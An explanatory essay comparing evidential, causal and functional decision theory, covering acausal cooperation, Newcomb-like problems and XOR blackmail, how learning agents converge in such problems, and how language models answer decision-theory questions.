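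FDT treats the circle differently because if Alice computes the same function as Bob, then Bob also computes the same function as Alice. If FDT agents were certain that all three ran the same procedure, each would send money to both of the others, because each would then pay $2 and receive $6. But if they were unsure who shared the procedure and had different information about it, their estimates could be as lopsided as those of EDT agents.

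### Disagreements that no observation can settle

A more basic objection to relying on credences is that some of them are never tested. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will pay with probability 0.9 if she pays and 0.2 if she refuses. She pays, and so does Bob. This gives some support to the 0.9, but nothing will ever confirm or refute the 0.2, because she didn't refuse. Someone who thought the 0.2 should have been 0.8 would put her influence at 0.1 and advise her to keep her dollar.

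If two agents disagree about a mathematical statement, a proof can show who is right, but they have no similar way to settle what Bob's program would have output if Alice's had output something else, since her program couldn't have done so. Agents could therefore come to agree about all the mathematics they can test, including what each other's programs actually output, and still disagree permanently about evidential correlations.

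Such a disagreement can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Alice is considering committing to help distant agents. Her rules of thumb for predicting programs suggest that Bob would be less likely to help if she made the commitment, so she doesn't. Bob's suggest that he would have reciprocated. Neither discovers a mistake, because Alice never made the commitment, and agents like them could keep failing to cooperate indefinitely. Even a conversation might not solve this. If Alice announced "I will help if you do", Bob would learn for certain only that her program outputs that sentence. He would still have to use his own rules of thumb to judge what it indicates about her behaviour.

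There is some reason to expect agreement. An agent who is still deciding doesn't know which of her suppositions will come true, so she applies the same rules of thumb to all of them, and whichever one comes true tests those rules. The belief that a near-copy will act as she does probably gets a lot of support from such tests. Beliefs about very different minds get less, because there are far more possible interactions to form beliefs about than outcomes to learn from.

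Two people who disagree about how strongly a distant agent correlates with them could compare their rules of thumb instead of the credences those rules produce. They could test both sets of rules on mathematical questions whose answers they can check. The most thorough method is to have both sets compete in a single logical inductor, which works like a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements and successful programs gain more influence over the prices. The market's prices would then give a joint estimate. Running two separate markets and combining the most successful bettors from each would take less computation.

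The remedy assumes that rules that do well on questions with answers also do well on questions without them. It also works better for people who can talk to each other, such as researchers who disagree about ECL, than for Alice and Bob, who are on opposite sides of the universe. Alice and Bob would have to settle independently on the same way of merging their rules, which requires much of the agreement the remedy was supposed to provide. The testing also has to stop before anyone works out what the distant agent does, because after that Alice's choice would no longer be evidence about it.

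FDT would escape this objection if there were a discoverable fact about which outputs depend on which. Its defenders have a plausible candidate for such a fact in the case of exact copies. For near-copies, they need a theory of logical counterfactuals that does not yet exist, and no observation can show what would have followed from an output that never occurred. Two FDT agents could therefore use different dependency graphs, agree about every actual output, and still disagree about whether to cooperate.

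### Correlation with agents who want other things

Even if agents could agree on how to measure correlation, it might be strongest where it is least useful. DiGiovanni sketches a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni's doubts about ECL apply to humans, early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences.

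In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler argues for a similar conclusion in more detail, though he warns that the piece may not reflect his current views. He accepts ECL in theory but disputes the assumption that the agents who correlate with us have values roughly representative of everyone willing to cooperate acausally. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. Alice's reaction to an argument can depend on her mood or on who presents it, so even the decisions of two versions of her on different days might not be linked.

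Buhler draws an analogy with biology. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, the reason is usually common descent rather than separate evolution towards the same form. Agents similar enough for their decisions to be linked have probably had similar histories too, which would tend to give them similar values. The few linked agents with other values would be an unusual group, and Buhler sees no practical way to find out what they want. He concludes that people should act as they would have without ECL.

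The fragility of the links isn't enough to establish this. For simplicity, Buhler treats two agents as either linked or not, whereas an EDT agent can add up many weak influences. Moods and chance events would also weaken Alice's correlation with agents who share her values, so they don't by themselves make her losses from compromise exceed her gains. The claim that linked agents tend to share values is a stronger objection, and the number of agents doesn't answer it. Treutlein's comparison of gains and losses can be adapted to show why. Suppose a million agents share Alice's values and a million don't. She gains 2 units for each agent with different values who compromises, and loses 1 unit for each agent with her values who does.

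| Influence on agents with other values | Influence on agents with her values | Expected result if Alice compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 20,000 − 10,000 = +10,000 units |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2,000 − 10,000 = −8,000 units |

If there were a thousand times as many agents of both kinds, she would lose a thousand times as much. Compromise would be worthwhile in the second row only if each agent with other values brought her more than 10 units.

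A defender of ECL can reply that the decision to compromise is unusually abstract. Someone who cares about art and someone who cares about suffering can both follow the same argument for helping other agents' values, because the argument doesn't depend on their own values. That could make the two influences similar. Nobody has measured either, and Buhler admits that part of his case relies on intuition. His argument gives EDT agents a reason to doubt that ECL should change their priorities, but it doesn't show that the influences differ enough to make compromise a mistake.

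FDT seems more exposed to this problem than EDT. According to a comment on *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, which draws on an argument by Sylvester Kollin, no real agent can carry out the calculations of ideal FDT. Real agents need shortcuts for estimating expected utilities and for fitting what they perceive into their models of the world. Two agents are extremely unlikely to use exactly the same shortcuts unless they are exact copies, and exact copies share their values, so they can only coordinate, not trade. On this strict reading, an FDT agent has no influence on agents with other values, whereas an EDT agent may still have a small influence.

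FDT's defenders could avoid this result by treating an agent's values as an input to the procedure. Alice and a distant agent with other values might then run the same function, which takes any set of values and returns an action. If Alice follows FDT, she could choose the policy "compromise, whatever your values are" for that function, and both agents would follow it. This would allow trade between agents who aren't copies, provided they do run the same function despite their different shortcuts.

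## Do agents that learn from experience come to reason evidentially?

Some agents that learn from experience do come to reason evidentially. A program that repeats a choice and tracks the average reward for each action is estimating the quantities that evidential decision theory (EDT) uses, so it often ends up doing what EDT recommends. Learning does not support functional decision theory (FDT) in this way, because a record of actions and rewards contains no logical counterfactuals. But the outcome depends on which averages the program keeps and on what the rest of the world responds to. In one realistic version of Newcomb's problem, standard learning methods push a program towards taking both boxes.

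### What each theory needs from observation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares what an agent has to know to apply each theory, using Judea Pearl's three-rung hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether people who take one box tend to find a million in it. The middle rung covers interventions, such as what would happen if someone made a person take one box. The top rung covers counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. An agent needs only the lowest rung to apply EDT, but needs the middle one to apply causal decision theory (CDT) or FDT.

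Suppose you watch 200 people play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. A hundred take one box, and 99 of them find $1,000,000. The other hundred take both boxes, and one of them finds the million in addition to the $1,000 they all get. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. An EDT agent would use these averages as the expected payoffs of the two choices.

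A CDT agent needs data from an experiment in which, after the predictor has filled the boxes, an experimenter flips a coin for each player and tells them what to take. If half the opaque boxes are full, players told to take one box average $500,000 and those told to take both average $501,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the experimenter has to act from outside the system, since a predictor who foresaw the coin flips would spoil the result.

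An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could find this out by giving people decision rules at random before the predictor studies them. But this doesn't work for Alice and Bob, who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If the experimenter reprograms Alice, Bob's program stays the same. The experimenter could reprogram Bob too, but only after deciding that his program counts as another instance of hers, which is what the experiment was meant to establish. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem", meaning that nobody can yet explain how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know, even in principle.

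Experiments can answer some hypothetical questions about a program, such as what it would do with different inputs. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that run a copy of a learning program on an altered history, such as one in which every past reward was zero. But a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so no experiment can show what else would be true if it gave a different one.

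EDT also has an advantage over CDT here. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers pairs of models that assign the same probabilities to everything the agent can observe but make different assumptions about hidden facts. In one model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box beforehand. In the other, the million appears at random after the choice, with probability 0.99 for those who take one box and 0.01 for those who take both. An agent could never tell the two models apart by watching players' choices and winnings. EDT recommends one box in both, while CDT recommends both boxes in the first model and one in the second. A critic can regard it as a fault that EDT gives the same recommendation in both, since the models describe different worlds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For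 Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) objects that both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

### A learner that repeats Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such programs in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box contains 5 units and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing.

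Suppose the predictor forecasts each individual action and is right 90% of the time. A learner tries each action ten times, with typical luck:

| Action | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Total reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 9 times, for 10 each | once, for 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Take both boxes | once, for 15 | 9 times, for 5 each | 60 | 6 |

The learner then takes one box, apart from an occasional experiment. With these payoffs, it would do the same with any predictor who is right more than 75% of the time. It doesn't need to know that there is a predictor, or even that the boxes were filled before it chose.

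In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) makes the general argument using a learner that follows what psychologists call the law of effect. When this learner faces a Newcomb-like problem, it chooses actions that were followed by high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. The average reward after an action estimates the expected reward conditional on that action, so choosing the action with the highest average amounts to following EDT. Oesterheld calls the proof trivial but thinks the result is worth stating because it surprises many people.

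The rule requires a series of similar problems with observed outcomes and rewards that reflect what really happened. An AI system may instead receive its rewards from an overseer who judges its actions. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) argues that two decision theories then guide the agent, its own and the one the overseer uses to evaluate actions. Suppose an overseer who follows CDT thinks the opaque box in the original problem is equally likely to be full or empty. She scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. A program that averages her scores learns to take both boxes, even though the same method led to EDT above.

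What an agent learns also depends on whose record it learns from. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of being infected. Suppose half of all people are infected, 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people pet the kitten, petting adds 1 unit, and infection subtracts 10. People who pet the kitten then average 1 − 9 = −8 units, and those who don't average −1. An agent that learns from the whole population's record will therefore not pet the kitten.

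An agent who learns from her own record reaches the opposite conclusion. Petting the kitten gets her −9 units rather than −10 if she is infected throughout, and 1 rather than 0 if she is healthy throughout, so petting is better by 1 unit in both cases. This is compatible with EDT, because her rewards have already revealed whether she is infected, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. But an agent facing the decision for the first time has only other people's records, and she has to judge whether the correlation in them applies to her.

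### When the predictor reads the policy

A program that chooses at random may be unpredictable in any single round, but someone who knows its source code could still predict how often it takes one box. Bell and colleagues consider this the more realistic case for AI systems. In their version of the problem, if the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the program does in that round. Taking one box then yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5.

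| Probability of taking one box | Average after taking one box | Average after taking both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Taking both boxes looks better by 5 units at every stage, so a learner that gradually adjusts its probabilities while measuring both actions takes both boxes more and more often. It ends up with 5 units per round, although a program that always took one box would get 10.

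Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Their theorem covers learners that, in the long run, almost always choose the action they rate highest, and whose ratings become accurate if their policy settles. Any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

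The theorem applies to cooperation between copies. When a learner plays a symmetrical game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. Suppose Alice and Bob share a policy of paying with probability p but draw their random numbers separately. Alice then gets 3p − 1 dollars on average when she pays and 3p when she refuses, so refusing always looks better by $1. If their shared policy settles, they always refuse and get nothing, although always paying would get them $2 each.

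This doesn't mean that the learner has switched from EDT to CDT, because an EDT agent who knows p also refuses. She and Bob use separate random numbers, so she sees herself as having no influence on him. She would cooperate only if she were choosing the probability itself, since a higher value for her is evidence of a higher value for Bob. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies of learning in Newcomb-like problems mostly had the learner assign values to the things it chooses, such as whole policies. A learner of this kind does converge on the option with the highest evidential expected utility. In the table above, it would compare 9.5 with 7.5 and 5.5, and learn to take one box.

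There are also several ways a learner can take one box without contradicting the theorem. A learner that stops experimenting can settle on one box because it never finds out how much better taking both would be. Other learners never settle. Suppose a learner takes whichever action has the higher lifetime average, except for one random experiment in every thousand rounds. Its average is 9.99 for one box, which it has usually taken, and 9.96 for both boxes, which it has taken a hundred times. An experiment with both boxes now yields 15 and raises that average to 10.01. The learner switches to taking both boxes, the predictor notices and leaves the opaque box empty, and a reward of 5 brings the average back down to 9.96. The learner then returns to one box and repeats this cycle indefinitely, taking one box in about 99.8% of rounds.

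The same learner could also get stuck taking both boxes if it started that way, since whenever it tried taking only one, it would find that box empty. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies allow both outcomes.

In other problems, some learners never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-rated action never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which learners that can mix evenly still move away from the only ratifiable policy.

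### Conditioning on the next action or on a whole plan

The choice between actions and policies also arises for an EDT agent who already has a complete model of her situation. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT to agents who act repeatedly and find two natural versions. An action-evidential agent conditions on her next action, while a policy-evidential agent conditions on everything she plans to do for the rest of her life. Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT has only one version, because a CDT agent never treats her future actions as evidence.

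They illustrate the difference by adding a doctor to the kitten problem. Before any encounter with a kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to detect and remove the parasite. A policy-evidential agent knows she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one. She treats this as evidence that she is healthy, so she doesn't pay the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count that evidence until she meets a kitten, so she goes to the doctor. Both refuse to pet the kitten, whereas a CDT agent goes to the doctor and pets it.

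Both kinds of EDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. They also avoid looking into the opaque box beforehand, even if allowed, because they would take both boxes once they knew what was in it. A CDT agent doesn't care whether she looks.

Data on actions and outcomes can provide the conditional probabilities for either version of EDT, but can't determine which version to follow. The learnability argument therefore supports a family of evidential theories that sometimes disagree. Everitt and colleagues also don't show that an agent could learn an accurate model in which every action has positive probability, because they give their agents one from the start.

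### Bayesian agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, describes agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes that contain them. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else they observe, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own actions as coming from outside what it models. An agent's action can then be evidence about other agents, either because the agents share an origin, like AI systems built from the same model, or because they independently found similar solutions to a similar task.

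For example, suppose Alice starts with credence 1/2 that Bob runs the same program as she does and 1/2 that he flips a fair coin. They play five rounds, each paying in some and refusing in others, and their choices always match. A fair coin would match her choices in all five rounds with probability 1/32, so her credence in the shared program rises to 32/33, or about 0.97. Her perceived influence on Bob is now also about 0.97, so she expects to gain 3 × 0.97 − 1 = $1.91 more by paying than by refusing.

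Alice could learn much less if both had paid in all five rounds. That record would fit the hypothesis that Bob always pays, whatever program Alice runs, just as well as the hypothesis that they share a program, and if Bob always pays, she has no influence on him. Agents can learn from experience whether their choices are correlated or just fixed habits only when their behaviour varies.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains four main results about such agents:

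- **Subjective equilibrium.** If the true universe is among each agent's hypotheses, a condition known as a "grain of truth", the agents converge to approximately optimal behaviour by their own beliefs. Those include beliefs about how their choices correlate with those of others.
- **Embedded equilibrium.** Under additional conditions, they converge towards behaviour that is optimal given the real similarities between them.
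- **A prior that favours similarity.** If the agents start with more credence in universes that have shorter descriptions, they always expect some dependence between their own policy and the rest of the world. A universe with two similar agents takes less space to describe than one with two unrelated agents.
- **Existence.** An idealised predictor can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition even when the universe contains other agents that use the same predictor.

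The last result matters because the condition is hard to meet. If Alice adds Bob's policy to her hypotheses, her own best policy may change. Bob then has to add her new policy to his hypotheses, which may change his policy in turn. The idealised predictor avoids this loop because its hypotheses already include the agents who reason with it.

These results show that rational learners can cooperate, but don't guarantee that they will. Two agents who believe that their choices are independent can keep refusing to pay in a subjective equilibrium, since they may never observe what would have happened if they had paid. The simplicity prior always implies some positive dependence, but it could be far below the 1/3 that Alice needs. Bayesian learning alone also doesn't lead to cooperation. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian agents who don't predict themselves converge to approximate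 Nash equilibria in repeated games if they satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. The Google team's agents reason evidentially because their designers gave them a joint model of their actions and observations, not because they learned to do so from their rewards.

An agent that predicts itself accurately can also become certain of its action before it acts, which brings back the problem of conditioning on actions with probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that even agents that don't know every logical truth may run into this problem.

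### Language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and one that acts in the world predicts its own actions with the same mechanism it uses to predict everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore treats its agents as a theoretical model of such systems.

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions that test how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the dataset, now called DTBench, as having 537 handwritten questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives samples from a similar set, including an attitude question about playing the prisoner's dilemma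 against an exact copy and a capability question about whether someone about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask.

Among the models available in 2024, those that did better on the capability questions or on general benchmarks were more likely to favour taking one box. The pattern has persisted in newer models. By 2026, the correlation between capability on DTBench and preferring EDT's answers to CDT's was about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. It could be better reasoning, but models also train on large amounts of online writing that defends taking one box, and some may train on other models' output.

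These results provide little evidence about whether EDT is better than FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to most DTBench questions. When asked directly which theory they prefer, current models tend to name FDT or an updateless theory. In one 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The models had read about Newcomb's problem but had not played it for rewards, so none of this is learning from experience in Oesterheld's sense.

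In a small experiment in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on rewards from a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, and the model moved towards CDT. Each player could give up 1 point to give the other 2. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores 2 × 7/15 − 1, or about −0.07, and each defector scores 2 × 8/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, although every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all defected. This is the same mechanism as in Bell and colleagues' theorem.

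The training also made the model 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers chose a simple game that would produce the effect with few resources, so the experiment shows that such training can change a model's views, but not how much ordinary training does. Scoring all 16 answers together as one policy would have rewarded cooperation instead.

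### What a defender of FDT can reply

A defender of FDT can accept all these results and deny that they favour EDT, because how a training method behaves doesn't show which choice is rational. Bell and colleagues' learner ends up taking both boxes, but few people would conclude from this that taking both is rational, especially as the learner earns half of what it could. A learner that ends up taking one box gives EDT no better support. Everitt and colleagues judge theories by how much utility they obtain, and find that CDT does badly in variations of Newcomb's problem and EDT in the kitten problems, so they accept neither as the final answer.

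This reply works against the claim that learning vindicates EDT, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that EDT is easier to apply. An EDT agent who overestimates a correlation can discover her mistake by watching what similar agents do. An FDT agent can use the same observations to estimate how often two procedures agree, but she has no comparable way to check whether one output depends on the other.

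Even this advantage is small when a choice has no precedent. Someone deciding whether to adopt evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has no record of how similar decisions turned out, and she will never see how distant agents respond. Suppose she gives up 1 unit each time she promotes their values, and their help is worth 10 units to her but arrives in places she can't observe. Her observed rewards would average −1 for helping and 0 for refusing, so a learner that relied on them would stop helping. To act on ECL, an EDT agent has to extrapolate from cases she can observe, such as how often people with similar habits of thought choose alike. She has to rely on an untested judgement about which similarities carry over to distant agents.

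## What do defenders of functional decision theory say the evidential account gets wrong?

Defenders of functional decision theory say that evidential decision theory (EDT) makes agents act on correlations that their choices don't control. Their best examples count against EDT even when the agent uses all her evidence. Most of these examples don't undermine cooperation between similar agents, though, because agents who cooperate with their copies end up better off than agents who refuse.

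### Conditionals used as counterfactuals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT fails because it uses conditionals as if they were counterfactuals. A conditional credence is what an agent should believe if she learns that she acted in a certain way, while a counterfactual is about what would have been different if she had. In their example, an agent chooses between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Learning that she chose the $1 would suggest that something made it worth choosing, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had chosen it over the $100, the only difference would have been that she was poorer. David Lewis made a similar charge in 1981, accusing EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

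The example of the two bills is a problem only for an agent with incomplete evidence. If she has looked around and seen no stranger, learning that she took the $1 would suggest that she acted on a whim or by mistake, and neither would make the bill worth more. She therefore takes the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder version, the cosmic ray problem. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray hits her brain, making her do the opposite of what she would have done and leaving her in need of a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had hit her, and she would lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Agents who follow causal decision theory (CDT) or FDT ignore this correlation and take the $100.

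The trap requires extreme credences. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an EDT agent takes the $1 only if her credence that she would choose the $100 of her own accord is below about nine in a million. Someone who knows that she likes money has no reason to be so sure of choosing the $1. The opposite belief, that she almost always takes the $100, would also be self-confirming. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an EDT agent's choice depends on her prior in a way that the other agents' choices do not.

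This complaint does apply to cooperation between Alice and Bob, who can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Suppose they are copies and Alice is almost certain that both will pay. The only explanation for her refusing might then be a cosmic ray, and in that case her refusal would be no evidence about what Bob does. She would do better to refuse, as with the lone refusals discussed earlier. An FDT agent doesn't have this problem.

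### XOR blackmail

In 2015, Soares and a co-author devised a problem called XOR blackmail, which doesn't depend on extreme credences. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"): the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. The rule is stated in the letter, and the predictor never makes a mistake.

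| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | letter | no letter |
| Termites | no letter | letter |

If the homeowner follows EDT when she receives the letter, she reasons that recipients who pay have no termites and lose $1,000, while recipients who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. Paying looks better by $999,000, so she pays.

But her payment does nothing for the house. Suppose 1% of houses have termites, and compare 10,000 homeowners who would refuse with 10,000 who would pay:

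| | Refusers | Payers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 100 | 9,900 |
| Termite damage | $100,000,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Payments to the predictor | $0 | $9,900,000 |
| Average loss per homeowner | $10,000 | $10,990 |

Both groups have the same number of infested houses. The payers each spend $990 more, and the only other difference is that they receive 99 times as many letters.

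An FDT agent refuses. As Soares and Levinstein describe her reasoning, a different output of her algorithm might change whether she got the letter, but it wouldn't change whether she has termites. (They count a payer with termites as losing $1,001,000. By their own reasoning, the predictor wouldn't have sent her the letter, so she would lose only the $1,000,000. Refusing is still never worse, and it saves $1,000 if there are no termites.)

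A CDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. If he has termites, he thinks he would have received the letter even if he had been going to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this would require the infallible predictor to make a mistake.

The problem affects even EDT agents who use all their evidence. The homeowner still pays if she knows exactly what she wants, how she decides and even that she is going to pay. The predictor doesn't have to be infallible either. If 1% of houses have termites, 52% accuracy is enough. Once she has the letter, her credence in termites is about 1.08% if she refuses and 0.92% if she pays. That difference is worth about $1,590 to her, more than the $1,000 demanded.

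A defender of EDT can point out that everyone who has to make this decision has received a letter, and that among those people, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000. But the predictor selected the two groups differently, sending letters only to the 1% of refusers who have termites and the 99% of payers who don't. An updateless EDT agent would use the averages for all homeowners and refuse. A version of the problem that replaces the termites with a mathematical fact is a harder test of that reply.

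The same trick can produce false reasons to cooperate. Suppose Bob is a stranger who pays half the time, and his choice is independent of Alice's. An honest messenger can predict both of them, and contacts Alice if and only if her response to the message will match Bob's choice. If she hears nothing, she keeps her dollar. If Alice follows EDT, then when the message arrives she expects $2 if she pays and nothing if she refuses, so she pays. But a policy of paying when she gets the message averages only $1, because she gets $2 when Bob pays and nothing when he refuses. A policy of refusing averages $1.50, because she gets $3 when Bob pays and still gets nothing when he refuses.

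Without such a messenger, Alice's information about Bob doesn't depend on a prediction of her own choice. If Alice and Bob are copies who have heard nothing, they end up with $2 each by paying and nothing by refusing. XOR blackmail therefore gives no reason to refuse in that game, but it does show that someone who can predict an EDT agent and control what she learns could make her pay for a correlation that is useless to her. Acausal cooperation, in which the agents don't communicate, normally involves no such person.

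### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion problem is older and better known. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer. Of the people with the lesion, 99% get the cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000.

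If she follows EDT and treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, she expects $11,000 from smoking and $990,000 from refraining, so she refrains. These are the same figures as for taking two boxes and one box in Newcomb's problem. Critics of EDT think refraining is clearly wrong here, because it can't remove a lesion.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and not smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and use a CDT agent to show why. If he could bind himself to take one box before the predictor makes the prediction, he would, because this would make him much more likely to get the million. But he would not bind himself to avoid smoking, even before any cancer develops, because he would give up a pleasure without lowering his risk of cancer.

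An FDT agent also takes one box and smokes, but without any binding. This is because the predictor models her decision procedure, whereas the lesion does not respond to what that procedure outputs.

EDT's defenders reply with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. It is named after a feeling, or "tickle", that the agent notices before she acts. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence.

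Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it and 10% of those without it feel an urge to smoke. Of the people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else smokes. If an agent knows only these statistics and hasn't noticed an urge, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.90 conditional on smoking and about 0.23 conditional on refraining. Once she notices the urge, her credence is 0.90 whether or not she smokes, so an EDT agent smokes.

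FDT's defenders largely accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They add that it is even more unfair to EDT than people suppose, because if the agent lived among EDT agents, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The problem works only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, doesn't know that they do, and is uncertain about her own desires.

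Their main answer is that the tickle defence doesn't help in XOR blackmail, where the homeowner can't learn whether she has termites from any feeling she notices. They also note that a version of EDT that uses the tickle defence to justify smoking can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows them, her choice may give her no further evidence about the prediction.

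This second point matters for cooperation. If Alice and Bob merely shared an upbringing, the tickle defence removes the false correlation between their choices, provided Alice notices the inclination her upbringing gave her. But if she could also notice what their shared way of reasoning was about to conclude, her choice would give her no further evidence about Bob, and she would lose her reason to pay. Evidential cooperation therefore requires an agent who knows her desires but doesn't know what she will decide until she finishes deliberating. This describes most people reasonably well, but FDT doesn't need this limit on self-knowledge.

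### Paying to avoid free information

Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving free information, since she can ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that EDT agents sometimes expect this. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a simple example based on Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters will tell her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1 not to. The predictor has foreseen whether she will pay and which boxes she will take, and has filled the opaque box only if she will take that box alone.

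An EDT agent knows that if she learns what is in the opaque box, she will take both boxes, whatever it is. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she accepts the information, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. If she pays $1 to remain ignorant, she will take one box and expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999, so she would pay the $1, and would still pay if the fee were anything up to $979,000.

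An FDT agent wouldn't pay anything, because she would take one box even if she could see that the opaque box was full. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never assign negative value to information, since they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. But this means that an FDT agent who sees both sums in front of her leaves $1,000 behind, which many people find unreasonable.

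The EDT agent is paying to prevent her later self from making a choice that she now regards as a mistake. She hasn't overlooked any evidence, and she isn't trying to believe something false. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less troublesome for EDT than paying for good news alone, because the fee affects what she later does. Even at no charge, the information can also leave her worse off, since the predictor responds to what she will do once she has it.

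The objection applies directly to cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies, both EDT agents, and each can see a perfectly reliable forecast of the other's choice before deciding. Once Alice knows what Bob will do, she has no reason to pay. If both look, both refuse and get nothing, whereas if neither looks, both pay and end up $2 ahead. Alice would therefore pay up to $2 to avoid seeing the forecast, provided she is sure Bob won't look either. An EDT agent who wants to cooperate has to be careful about what she learns, or commit before she learns it.

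People who practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are unlikely to receive such forecasts about distant agents, but learning more about how those agents behave could similarly weaken their own reason to cooperate.

### A coin, a red light and a dollar

Isaacs and Levinstein accept Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. People still disagree about whether to take one box. FDT also recommends one box, and so does cohesive decision theory, on which people should do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the start of their lives. Neither theory's reason is that taking one box would be good news, so taking one box isn't in itself a sign of managing the news. A better test would be a case in which EDT alone recommends something foolish.

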